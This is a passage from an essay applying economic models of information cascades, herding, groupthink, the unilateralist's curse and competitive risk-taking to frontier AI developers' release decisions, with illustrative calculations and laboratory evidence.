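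Developer A sees only its own test result. It releases after a clean result and holds back after an alarm, so everyone can infer its result from its decision. If A releases and Developer B also gets a clean result, B releases too. If A releases but B gets an alarm, the two results cancel out, and B flips a coin.

Suppose B also releases and Developer C then gets an alarm. C knows that A's test was clean and that B's probably was. Two releases in a row are about three times as likely if the system is safe (59.5%) as if it is dangerous (19.5%). C's alarm reduces these odds to 1.3 to 1, which still leaves a 57% chance that the system is safe, so C releases despite the alarm. Developer D learns nothing from C's release, because C would have released whatever its test had found. D is therefore in the same position as C and also releases whatever its own test finds, as does every developer after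 D. If A and B had made opposite decisions, the two would have cancelled out and C would have been in A's original position.

The table shows how often developers end up in each situation if the system is in fact dangerous.

| Developers so far | Cascade of holding back (right) | Cascade of releases (wrong) | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
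| Many | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0% |

About a quarter of cascades are wrong. A developer that relied on its own test alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so each one has good reason to copy. But copying leaves most of the developers' test results unused. Five developers that pooled their results and followed the majority would be wrong 16% of the time, and eleven would be wrong 8% of the time.

A cascade can start sooner if one developer has a better test. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, if A's test is slightly more accurate than the others', B defers to A whatever its own test finds, and everybody follows A's decision. Later developers would be better off if A's test were slightly worse than theirs, since B would then act on its own evidence and reveal it. A developer with a reputation for careful testing could also start a cascade by releasing first.

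*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which a group ignores almost all of its evidence. A hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants, and all of them start out thinking that the first has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine then get a private tip in favour of the second, but the one person whose tip favours the first chooses before the others. The next person's tip cancels that one out, so the initial 51% decides the choice, and all hundred go to what is almost certainly the worse restaurant. Similarly, a slight initial presumption in favour of release could lead all developers to release a system even if most of their private evidence was against it, while a slight presumption against release could make all of them too cautious.

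### What agreement is worth

Suppose five developers release the system one after another. An observer who treated the releases as five independent clean tests would put the chance that the system is dangerous at 1.4%. In a cascade, only the decisions of A and B carry information, and the chance is 25%. If a dangerous system were certain to cause catastrophe, the first figure would be below the 21% racing threshold in the running example and the second above it. A developer facing a cautious rival would therefore race if it misread the cascade and hold back if it understood it.

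Copying also hides warnings. If the system is dangerous, each of the last three developers has a 70% chance of getting an alarm, but would release the system even if it got one. Copying therefore reduces the visible disagreement between developers without giving anyone new information, so their agreement is weak evidence that the system is safe.

Agreement can be weak evidence even if nobody copies, because developers' errors may be correlated. If they all use the same flawed test, for example, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Five releases based on one shared test provide no more evidence than that test, which leaves a 30% chance of danger. Shared early optimism can also combine with copying. In *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023), rational investors watch each other invest in a technology of unknown quality, and a boom followed by a bust arises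 when the technology is unproductive and their early information was too optimistic. The flaw hidden from investors in this model is low productivity, but danger could stay hidden in the same way.

### What breaks a cascade

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can end it. Suppose that after a long run of releases, somebody publishes an alarm from a test that is right only 60% of the time. The odds of safety fall from about 3 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The next developer whose own test gives an alarm now thinks danger is more likely and holds back, so others can again infer its test result from its decision. A developer with a better private test could also end the run. An alarm from a test that is right 80% of the time would outweigh all the earlier releases, however many there were.

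Publishing evidence regularly helps much more than publishing it once. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a thousand decisions in which each private signal is right 75% of the time. They calculate that the group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time if nobody publishes evidence, 86% if one signal becomes public on average, and 98% if ten do. There are far fewer than a thousand frontier developers, so they would need to publish a much larger share of their results to get a similar benefit.

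Bikhchandani and colleagues show that publishing a very noisy report before anyone has decided may make some people worse off, because it changes what others can learn from the first decisions. This danger disappears once a cascade is under way, since decisions no longer reveal anything. Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices, a rule that everyone may prefer if they don't yet know their place in the queue. The equivalent for AI would be for developers to commit to their risk assessments before learning what their rivals had concluded.

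AI developers already publish some of their test results, so they know more about each other's evidence than the model assumes. This doesn't show whether they would want to publish more. Published results also can't settle a dispute between developers who interpret the same result differently.

### Copying to protect a reputation

An executive may copy a rival's decision without believing that the rival knows better. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers sometimes ignore important private information and imitate other managers to protect their reputations in the labour market, which is rational for them but bad for society.

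In Scharfstein and Stein's model, smart managers get useful evidence and dumb ones get noise, and nobody, including the managers, knows who is which. The market judges managers by their decisions and by how the investments turn out. They assume that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. Two managers who fail together may therefore both be smart but unlucky, while one who fails alone looks dumb.

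Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment published under the same title, show that managers will copy each other even without this assumption. A manager who wants to look smart picks the option most likely to prove right. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of being safe, tests are right 70% of the time, and one developer has released after a clean result. The next developer's test raises an alarm, which cancels the clean result and brings the chance of safety back to 60%. An executive who will be judged on being right still releases, because the system is more likely to be safe than not. But if a dangerous release costs twice what a safe one earns, the expected result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and the company should not release.

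The problem is that an executive's reputation depends on how often they are right, regardless of how much harm their errors do. This matters a great deal when a risk is unlikely but enormous. A board that punished large losses more severely than small ones would weaken the effect, but only for disasters the board survived. An executive who delays a release that rivals then make without incident will have to explain the delay, whereas no one would be left to hold an executive accountable for a catastrophe that killed everyone.

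Publishing test results may not stop this kind of copying. In the example, the executive already knows that one test was clean and the other raised an alarm, and releases anyway.

### When denial spreads

Developers could also share an error because the truth is unpleasant. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group working on a joint project whose members all receive the same news about its prospects and have no private information. They can't learn anything from one another's behaviour, so cascades are impossible. But they care about how hopeful they feel while they wait for the outcome. When the news is bad, each member can accept it and stop, or explain it away and carry on.

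One member's denial affects the others differently depending on whether carrying on with the project after bad news is harmful. If the project is still mildly useful to everyone, other people's denial makes the news easier to accept. If carrying on is harmful, their denial makes the true situation worse, which gives each member more reason to deny it too. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

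Denial can become self-sustaining in a group that could equally well have stayed realistic if

(1 − q)(G − B) < d × (−B).

Here q is the initial probability of good news, G and B are the project's value after good and bad news, with B negative, and d is the share of each member's result that depends on what the others do. The left-hand side is the ordinary appeal of believing that the project is good. The right-hand side is the harm from other people's denial, which a member can avoid facing by joining in.

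With invented values of q = 0.8, G = 1 and B = −1, the left-hand side is 0.4. If half of each member's result depends on the others, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the condition holds. If only 30% does, the right-hand side is 0.3 and the condition fails. Even when the condition holds, realism and collective denial are both stable only if members give hope an intermediate weight. If carrying on costs each member 0.2, denial costs nothing and nobody discounts the future, that weight must be between about 0.64 and 0.70 times the weight they give the final result, so the range in which a group could go either way can be narrow.

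According to Bénabou, collective denial is most likely in enterprises that use new and complex technology, usually make a profit but carry a small risk of disaster, and are hard for their members to leave. Enron's employees, for example, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold although they could have. When leaders affect their subordinates more than their subordinates affect them, denial spreads from the top down. Worse news can shock a group out of its delusion, but it can also push a realistic group into denial if the members' fates are closely tied.

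A frontier AI company resembles this description, especially if its staff hold much of their wealth in its shares. The model fits rival companies less well, because Bénabou's group members gain from each other's efforts when the news is good, whereas a developer may lose if its rival succeeds. A rival's recklessness does still make the true situation worse for everyone, which is the condition that makes denial contagious in the model.

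Publishing the evidence would do little against denial, because in Bénabou's model everybody has already seen it. Bénabou instead recommends protecting dissent in advance, for example with safeguards for whistle-blowers, since once bad news arrives the whole group may want to silence whoever reports it. The evidence that individuals discount bad news is fairly good. In experiments where people learned how they ranked on IQ, they adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. For whole firms, Bénabou had to rely mainly on case studies and official inquiries.

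### Do people really behave this way?

Laboratory tests of cascades have given mixed results. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, note that a 1997 experiment confirmed the theory and a 2000 experiment contradicted it on crucial points. They ran a larger version with 227 people and came to doubt that textbook cascades occur at all.

People seem to trust their own evidence more than they should in theory. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. A perfectly rational participant would do so at any odds above even. Developer C faced odds of 1.3 to 1, at which the average participant would have trusted the alarm. This tendency loses the participant money, but it lets those who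 choose later learn from the participant's choice.

Cascades that form in the laboratory tend not to last. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) had people make long sequences of decisions and found that cascades repeatedly formed and collapsed. When a cascade reversed, it usually changed from the wrong answer to the right one. Experience may also help. *Information Cascades* compared students with financial market professionals and found that the professionals formed fewer cascades, including fewer wrong ones, apparently because they were better at judging the quality of public signals.

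These experiments give some reason to doubt that developers would ignore a clear warning just because others had released their systems. They are less reassuring about the other two mechanisms, career worries and the wish to stay hopeful, because they were designed to test learning from others. A handful of developers may also make too few decisions to correct a wrong cascade, particularly if the first bad release could be catastrophic.

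None of these studies observed AI developers, so they provide no direct evidence that developers follow each other's release decisions, safety thresholds or risk estimates. A series of similar releases wouldn't be enough to show copying, because competition can produce the same pattern. In the running example, a developer that puts the risk at 30% races if its rival does, without changing its estimate. Risk assessments that a developer wrote before and after a rival's release would be better evidence. They would show that it copied the rival's judgement if its estimate fell although it had learned nothing else, and that it was responding to competition if its plans changed but its estimate didn't.

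Developers' responses to small pieces of news would offer another clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity based on rewards or penalties becomes stronger as more people join, while a cascade stays fragile however long it gets. If a modest public warning made several developers reconsider, copying would be a plausible explanation for their earlier agreement. If they accepted the warning and kept going, competition would be the more likely explanation.

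## Does the most optimistic developer set the pace?

Developers that ignored each other's decisions and trusted only their own tests would never start a cascade. But their estimates of the risk would still differ, and if a single developer can start a race, the lowest estimate may matter more than all the others combined.

### The unilateralist's curse

Economists call a version of this problem in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for an oilfield, and their estimates of its value are right on average. The company with the highest estimate usually wins, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay.

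Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the same effect among people who want only what is best for everyone. In their model, each of N agents can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The action has a true value V, which nobody knows and which is negative if the action would do more harm than good. Each agent sees V plus a random error, and acts if the result is above zero. The errors are independent, and no agent leans towards optimism or pessimism.

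If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an agent acts wrongly when its error is greater than +1, which has a probability p of 16%. All N agents refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

This comes to about 50% for four agents, 58% for five and 82% for ten. Each agent judges no worse in a larger group, and the average estimate gets more accurate. But the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, and it strays further from the truth as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. His decision was enough to introduce them, even though many other people could have done so and hadn't.

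### Five developers and a risk of 30%

In the running example, a developer facing cautious rivals races if it puts the risk of catastrophe below 21%. Suppose the true risk is 30%, and each developer's estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. These numbers are also invented, and the threshold stays at 21% for any number of developers. Each developer then has about an 18% chance of underestimating the risk enough to race. The chance that at least one races is 33% with two developers and 64% with five. The lowest of five estimates averages 18%, just under the threshold.

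One such mistake is enough to start a general race, because in the running example a developer does better by racing if its rival races.

The developers in this example are more self-interested than Bostrom and colleagues' agents. A developer that cared about its rival's payoff as much as its own would never race, since careful development produces the same prize without the danger. The 21% threshold exists only because the developers are self-interested. But self-interest alone wouldn't start this race. If everybody knew that the risk was 30%, each developer would hold back as long as the others did. Errors in their risk estimates make this restraint unlikely to last.

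An error of 10 points may be too small. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the answers of 1,321 AI researchers had a standard deviation of 23 points. With errors of that size, the chance that at least one of five developers races rises to 88%. But the answers don't follow a bell curve, and half were 5% or lower. If five developers each held the view of a randomly chosen respondent, the chance that at least one would be under the threshold is at least 97%. Nobody knows the true risk, so we can't tell how much of the spread is error. If the low answers are accurate, developers that act on them aren't making the mistake the curse describes.

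Shared errors, such as those from a flawed test that every developer uses, weaken the curse because each added opinion then raises the chance of an extreme one by less. If half the variance in each developer's error is shared, the chance that at least one of the five developers races drops from 64% to about 46%. So although independent judgement would prevent cascades, it makes this problem worse unless the developers also pool their findings.

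### Correcting for being the optimist

A careful bidder for an oilfield avoids the winner's curse by asking what the field is probably worth if every other company thinks it is worth less, and bidding on that basis. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar way to counter the unilateralist's curse, in which an agent assumes that its own estimate is the most favourable in the group and acts only if the action still looks worthwhile. They also describe two other ways, sharing information and deferring to the group. They don't claim that any of the three is always best, and they suspect that the full calculation needed for the first would usually be impractical for real people.

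They calculate how cautious an agent should be if true values and errors are both spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any reading above zero. With two agents, each should act only on a reading above 0.54, and with four, only on a reading above 1.

An agent with a reading of 0.54 is indifferent between acting and refraining. On average, half of any reading is error, so the reading alone implies an expected true value of 0.27. But the agent's choice matters only if the other agent refrains, which means the other's reading was below 0.54. Taking this into account lowers the expected value from 0.27 to zero.

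The same correction works in the running example. If every level of risk seemed equally plausible beforehand, the developer with the lowest of five estimates should raise it by about 12 percentage points. It would then race only if its original estimate was below about 9%. If the true risk were 30%, the chance that at least one developer races would fall from 64% to under 10%. A developer need not be altruistic to make this correction. If it races alone because it underestimated the risk, it makes itself worse off by its own standards, just as a company does when it overpays for an oilfield.

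To correct its own estimate of the risk, a developer has to know roughly how many rivals could start a race and how large everyone's errors are. It also has to believe its rivals judge the risk about as well as it does. If it attributes their worry to ignorance or marketing, it will see no reason to adjust its estimate.

### Would rational developers be cursed at all?

The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that if the correction is simply good reasoning, rational agents should make it without being told. It accepts the mathematics and says that Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge most of this point themselves, but it criticizes people for discussing the curse as though it applied to everybody.

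The essay considers researchers who each decide whether to write a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each gets a private impression that is correct with some fixed probability. If everyone follows their own impression, a researcher who likes the idea can reason that their choice matters only if nobody else writes the paper, in which case all the others must think it harmful. It would then be wiser not to write it. But if everyone reasons this way and decides not to write the paper whatever their impression, the others' decisions are no evidence of what they think, and the researcher should go back to trusting their own impression.

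The researchers can escape this circle by acting only some of the time. If there are fifteen of them, their impressions are right 75% of the time, and they would want the paper written if it were more likely to help than harm, each one who likes the idea should write it with a probability of about 15%. More generally, Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if agents are identical and can't communicate, the best strategy for all of them to share is also one that none of them can improve on by departing from it alone.

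If fifteen such researchers naively followed their impressions, at least one would write a harmful paper 99% of the time. By the essay's formulas, rational researchers would still write it about 43% of the time, and they would miss a beneficial paper about 18% of the time. They would do far better to share their impressions and take a majority vote, which would be wrong only about 2% of the time, whether the paper was harmful or beneficial.

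### Eight experiments on acting alone

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) examines how well people correct for the curse in practice. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary studies with 847. In some experiments, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges considered scenarios in which one person's decision could impose an outcome on everybody. In others, members of the public played games for money. In every case, the people who could impose the outcome shared a goal but had different information about whether the outcome would serve it.

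Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often imposed an outcome that looked only slightly better than the alternative based on their own information, even when others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes held back from an action that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed outcomes too often. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, fear of responsibility made this less common.

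In one of the games, a prize was in one of two boxes. The group opened Box A unless at least one member chose to impose Box B. Each member received a private hint about where the prize was and was told how likely the hint was to be right, from 51% to 100%. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a 2025 computer simulation, reconstructs this game and fits simple curves to Lewis and colleagues' data. The figures below come from that reconstruction, so they are second-hand and approximate.

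| Group size | Confidence people required, $0.01 prize | Confidence people required, $1 prize | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| 50 | 77% | 81% | 97% |

People in groups of three acted about as theory recommends, though slightly too cautiously when the prize was a dollar. But people hardly adjusted to the size of the group. If all members of a group of fifty imposed Box B whenever they were at least 77% confident in it, the group would open it in about 94% of the rounds in which the prize was in Box A, compared with about 6% at the best threshold.

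These results are mildly encouraging, because there are few frontier developers and their leaders know that the stakes are high. But I would not rely on them much. A developer that speeds up while its rivals do the same can share the blame with them, so it has less reason to fear being solely responsible. The participants in the experiments also shared a goal, whereas developers want to beat each other.

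### When every developer can choose how careful to be

In the models so far, each developer either races or holds back. Real developers choose among many degrees of care, and *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models that choice. Each of N players decides how loosely to restrict its technology. A looser system is stronger, but beyond some unknown critical level it causes a catastrophe that hits all the players. The danger depends only on the loosest system, an assumption called risk set by the fastest. If the loosest level is x, the probability of catastrophe is F(x).

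If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. A player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α, where α measures how much a small advantage counts. With two players and α = 3, a player whose system is 10% looser than its rival's wins 57% of the time. With α = 30, it wins 95% of the time. Each player's payoff is −1 if there is a catastrophe, 0 if it loses the contest, and π if it wins, where π can differ from player to player.

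In any stable outcome where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction. A player more careful than the loosest one could relax its restrictions to match without adding any danger, and this would improve its chance of winning, so it does so even if it cares little about the prize.

The common level depends only on the player that values winning most, whom Polborn calls the most reckless. Suppose everyone is at the same level and one player considers loosening by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, which is 0.75 points with two players and α = 3. Against this, it becomes slightly more likely to lose everything, meaning the 1 that a catastrophe costs and its expected share of the prize, π/N. The level can be stable only if the gain doesn't exceed the loss:

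[(N − 1)/N²] × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x).

The right-hand side, ε(x), is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when the loosest player loosens by 1%. The left-hand side is largest for the player with the highest π. If that player is willing to stay at the current level, so is everyone else. Otherwise, the other players' caution can't keep the level from rising.

Polborn considers a case in which danger rises in proportion to looseness and the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe (π = 0.1). With two players and α = 3, the safest stable outcome has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. With α = 30, the chance is 42%, although a developer without rivals would take no risk. Each player's expected payoff is then about −0.39, compared with 0.05 if they could share the prize safely. A worse outcome, in which everybody abandons restraint completely, is also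 always stable.

### What changes if beliefs differ

The players in Polborn's model differ in how much they want the prize but agree about the danger. The extension below assumes they disagree about the danger instead. It is not one of Polborn's results, and its numbers are illustrative.

Take two developers with π = 0.1 and α = 3, and suppose the pessimist thinks any given level of looseness is three times as dangerous as the optimist does. They still end up at the same level, because the more careful one would still gain by catching up. The optimist's calculation has the same form as before, so it loosens until it believes the risk is 6.7%. Because it sees less danger in each step, it goes three times as far as the pessimist would have gone in a race against an identical developer. The pessimist matches it and believes they are running a 20% risk.

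If the pessimist is right, 20% is the true risk. The general rule for this version of the model is

true risk = risk the optimist accepts × (true danger ÷ danger the optimist believes in).

An optimistic developer that underestimates the danger by half doubles the risk for everyone, while believing it is taking no more risk than a better-informed developer would.

The most optimistic developer is sure to set the pace only if no rival values winning more than it does. A developer that values winning twice as much as the optimist (π = 0.2) accepts a risk of 12% rather than 6.7%. If it also thinks the technology is twice as dangerous as the optimist does, it stops at a level the optimist considers 6% risky. The optimist would go up to 6.7%, so it sets the pace. But if the other developer thinks the technology is only one and a half times as dangerous, it continues to a level the optimist considers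 8% risky, and the more worried developer sets the pace.

To set the pace, the most optimistic developer must also be able to compete. In Polborn's model the players are equally capable, and in the unilateralist's curse any agent can act. But a very optimistic company years behind the frontier may not put any pressure on the leaders.

### Do more rivals make it worse?

Adding agents always worsens the unilateralist's curse, but adding players in Polborn's model makes the outcome safer, as long as the benefit of winning is no greater than the harm from a catastrophe. In the curse, each new agent adds another estimate, which could be seriously mistaken. Polborn's players make no mistakes about the danger, so a new player changes only the reward for cutting corners on safety. That reward shrinks as rivals are added because a slight advantage is less likely to decide the contest, while a catastrophe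 remains just as bad for each player.

Both effects are present if developers compete as Polborn describes and also misjudge the danger. The table combines them for π = 0.1 and α = 3, again as an extension of the model. It shows the true chance of catastrophe when the lowest estimate in the group equals its expected value.

| Typical error in judging the danger | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
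|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| A third of the true figure | 8.2% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Half of the true figure | 9.3% | 10.7% | 11.3% |

With moderate errors, a larger field is still safer, though by less. With large errors, the curse outweighs the benefit of a larger field, making it less safe. Real estimates vary widely, so the bottom row may be more realistic.

Polborn later co-wrote a model that reaches the opposite conclusion, even without mistaken beliefs. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both the industry's total speed and the risk of doom, because each firm spends a larger share on speed (University of Chicago, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). Armstrong,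 Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model also became more dangerous with more teams. The claim that two developers are the worst case therefore depends on the details of Polborn's contest, and basing policy on it would be unwise.

### The curse of the veto

Bostrom and colleagues point out that requiring everyone to agree before anyone goes ahead only reverses the unilateralist's curse. When any one agent can block an action, the most pessimistic agent decides, and good actions happen too rarely. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, though some vetoes reflect national interest rather than an honest difference of judgement.

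Suppose five developers are considering a joint step that is worth taking if its risk is below 21%, and the errors in their risk estimates again have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. How often they make the wrong choice depends on who decides.

| Who decides | Wrongly go ahead (true risk 30%) | Wrongly stop (true risk 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can go ahead | 64% | Under 0.1% |
| Majority vote | 5% | 2% |
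| Any one can veto | Under 0.1% | 52% |

Wrongly allowing a dangerous step can be worse than wrongly blocking a safe one, because developers can reconsider a veto next year, with better evidence, but can't undo a catastrophe. That is a good reason to require more than a bare majority for the most dangerous steps. It doesn't justify giving every participant a permanent veto, particularly if a participant might use it to hold back a rival.

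Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote restricted to those able to act may be skewed, because some people who thought the project a bad idea will never have acquired the means to carry it out. They also ask whether a country that intends to proceed whatever the result should have a vote. But collective restraint has worked before, when American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the following year. Where no vote is possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents imagine one and act only if they expect to win it. Their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", means that agents can still disagree with the majority.

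### Is acting alone usually a good thing?

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, objects that people who defied the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, have often done great good. It argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already restrain people enough, and that a general principle of deference would slow progress. It accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but considers well-meaning individuals a minor part of the danger from weapons.

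In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called embarrassing. They offered several replies. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. The curse may have offset an excessive deference to authority that has since weakened. Or humanity may have been lucky, having in effect made one long bet on science that turned out well.

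Survivorship bias is another reason not to rely on the historical record here. Other astronomers could have corrected Galileo if he had been wrong, but a mistake that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. The record therefore can't show how often to expect such mistakes.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse matters most where no institutions catch individual errors. Societies have many institutions that do this. A chemist can safely propose a promising drug that may have side effects, because years of trials will follow, and markets benefit from entrepreneurs whose ideas most people think worthless. Armstrong expects such protection to be missing for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future artificial intelligence as an example of all three.

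## Do races attract and keep optimists?

The calculations about the unilateralist's curse assumed that developers' estimates of the risk are right on average. This would be reasonable if developers were a random sample, but people choose whether to found AI companies, work for them or invest in them, and those who find the technology too dangerous may stay away or leave. The field could then lean towards optimism before anyone decides how fast to go. Optimism selection is the tendency of those who race hardest to have the lowest estimates of the risk.

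This example uses the same invented numbers as before, a true risk of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the estimates. If many groups could found a frontier developer but only those that put the risk below 25% do so, about 31% of the groups will found one, and their average estimate will be 19%. If five of them compete, the chance that at least one puts the risk below the racing threshold of 21% is 99%, compared with 64% for five picked at random from all the groups.

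### Optimism without bias

The groups in this example are optimistic because of how they entered the field, not because of their temperament. The economist Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that optimism arises in the same way whenever people with different prior beliefs choose between courses of action. People choose the course they think most likely to succeed, so they are more likely to choose one whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated.

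Suppose three plans for keeping advanced AI under control each have a 50% chance of working. People's estimates for each plan are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. Everyone adopts the plan they rate highest. On average, they give that plan a 58% chance and the two they rejected 46%. With ten plans, the average for the chosen plan would be 65%. It would also be higher if people disagreed more.

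Suppose two developers adopt different plans. Each gives its own plan a 58% chance of success and its rival's 46%, so each considers itself the safer one, although the plans are equally good. Van den Steen finds that the mechanism also leads people to expect to outperform others and to overestimate both their control over the outcome and the precision of their estimates.

Experience may not correct developers' optimism. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) shows that people with different priors tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck more than an outsider would, which hinders learning. A developer that trusts its plan will see a release without accidents as confirmation that the plan works, and may dismiss an accident as a fluke.

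The mechanism depends on people treating their disagreements as differences of opinion rather than as evidence. If developers shared a common prior, a developer could lower its estimate for whichever plan it had picked, as the careful oilfield bidder does.

### The market-entry experiment

Business owners rate their own chances higher than those of similar businesses. In a 1988 study by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, but only 39% gave odds that high to any business like theirs. Van den Steen's mechanism would produce this gap, but so would ordinary overconfidence.

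Camerer and Lovallo (1999) tested in the laboratory whether overconfidence draws too many people into a market. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, describe the design. In each round, every participant had $10, and all decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with a capacity of two, four, six or eight. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With a capacity of two, the first earned $33 and the second $17. Five excess entrants therefore reduced the group's total profit to zero.

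Each participant played 12 rounds with ranks set by chance and 12 with ranks set by skill. Puzzles measured skill in two of the eight sessions, and a quiz on sports and current events measured it in the other six. Nobody learned their rank until the end. Because the same people played under both conditions, a general taste for gambling can't explain a difference between the two kinds of round. Participants also earned $1 whenever they correctly forecast the number of entrants.

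More people entered when rank depended on skill. Entry was highest in sessions whose participants had known before signing up that skill would affect their pay. These participants apparently volunteered because they thought they were good, and overlooked that their competitors had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. The forecasts showed that people entered mainly because they expected to beat the other entrants, not because they underestimated how many there would be.

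AI development resembles the experiment in that people who join a developer because they trust themselves to build AI safely compete with others who joined a different one for the same reason. But the experiment has not replicated well. All the participants in six of the original eight sessions were men, so Danková and Servátka repeated it with 59 men and 59 women. They found only very weak evidence that skill-based ranking increased entry. Self-selection reduced entry, because the women who volunteered for those sessions did worse on the quiz than the men and sensibly stayed out more often. In a second experiment, in which participants added numbers, neither skill-based ranking nor self-selection had any effect on entry.

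Researchers also dispute the cause of excess entry. Grieco and Hogarth attribute it to people's preference for unknown odds in areas where they feel competent. They found no role for overconfidence, although they too observed reference group neglect. *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry* reports that both overconfidence and a preference for unknown odds raise entry when success depends on skill. Other experimenters have found excess entry in easy tasks but not in difficult ones, because people tend to think they are worse than others at difficult things. Controlling a superintelligent system is presumably very difficult, so this result gives some reason to expect less overconfidence among AI developers.

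These experiments are therefore weak evidence about AI companies. The failed replication doesn't undermine Van den Steen's argument, which depends only on disagreement and free choice, not on psychological bias.

### Founders, investors and staff

How strongly entry into the race favors people who think the risk is low depends on who is entering. Founding a new frontier developer may noticeably increase the danger, so potential founders who think the risk is high have a good reason not to go ahead.

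An investor who cares only about money has much less reason to stay away. A catastrophe that killed everyone would wipe out savings accounts and government bonds along with AI shares, so believing in that risk lowers the expected return on all of them in the same proportion and doesn't change which looks best. An investor who puts the risk at 30% may therefore buy the same shares as one who puts it at 1%. Pessimists can't correct the price by betting against the shares, because they couldn't collect if the catastrophe happened. Funding therefore selects for people who expect large profits if all goes well, whatever they think of the danger.

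A researcher considering a job is in a similar position, since one more employee hardly changes the risk. Selection for optimists among staff must therefore happen mostly because pessimists stay away or leave out of conscience, or because they are uncomfortable working with people who disagree with them.

If races strongly selected for optimists, staff at frontier developers should worry less than researchers elsewhere, but the available comparisons suggest the opposite. In an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), every participant from a frontier company took seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, and reported regular internal discussions of it. One was impressed by how openly the company's leaders raised such worries. Academics had often given the matter little thought. The UCL Centre for Responsible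 Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most. Most did not name an existential threat. The survey doesn't directly measure the gap between frontier staff and other researchers, because a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, and the sample included people in industry.

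Academics may also believe in the risk but be reluctant to speak about it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic, traces academics' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad name for promising too much. The paper adds that AI is now so capable that little speculation is needed. Opinion outside the companies may be shifting accordingly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

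None of this rules out selection. Field found that people who know the safety arguments better tend to worry more, and staff at frontier companies hear those arguments often. The companies could therefore attract people who are less worried than average but become more worried on the job.

### Who leaves and who stays

People have been leaving frontier developers over safety concerns for years. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in 2024, publicly complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year after losing confidence that it would act responsibly.

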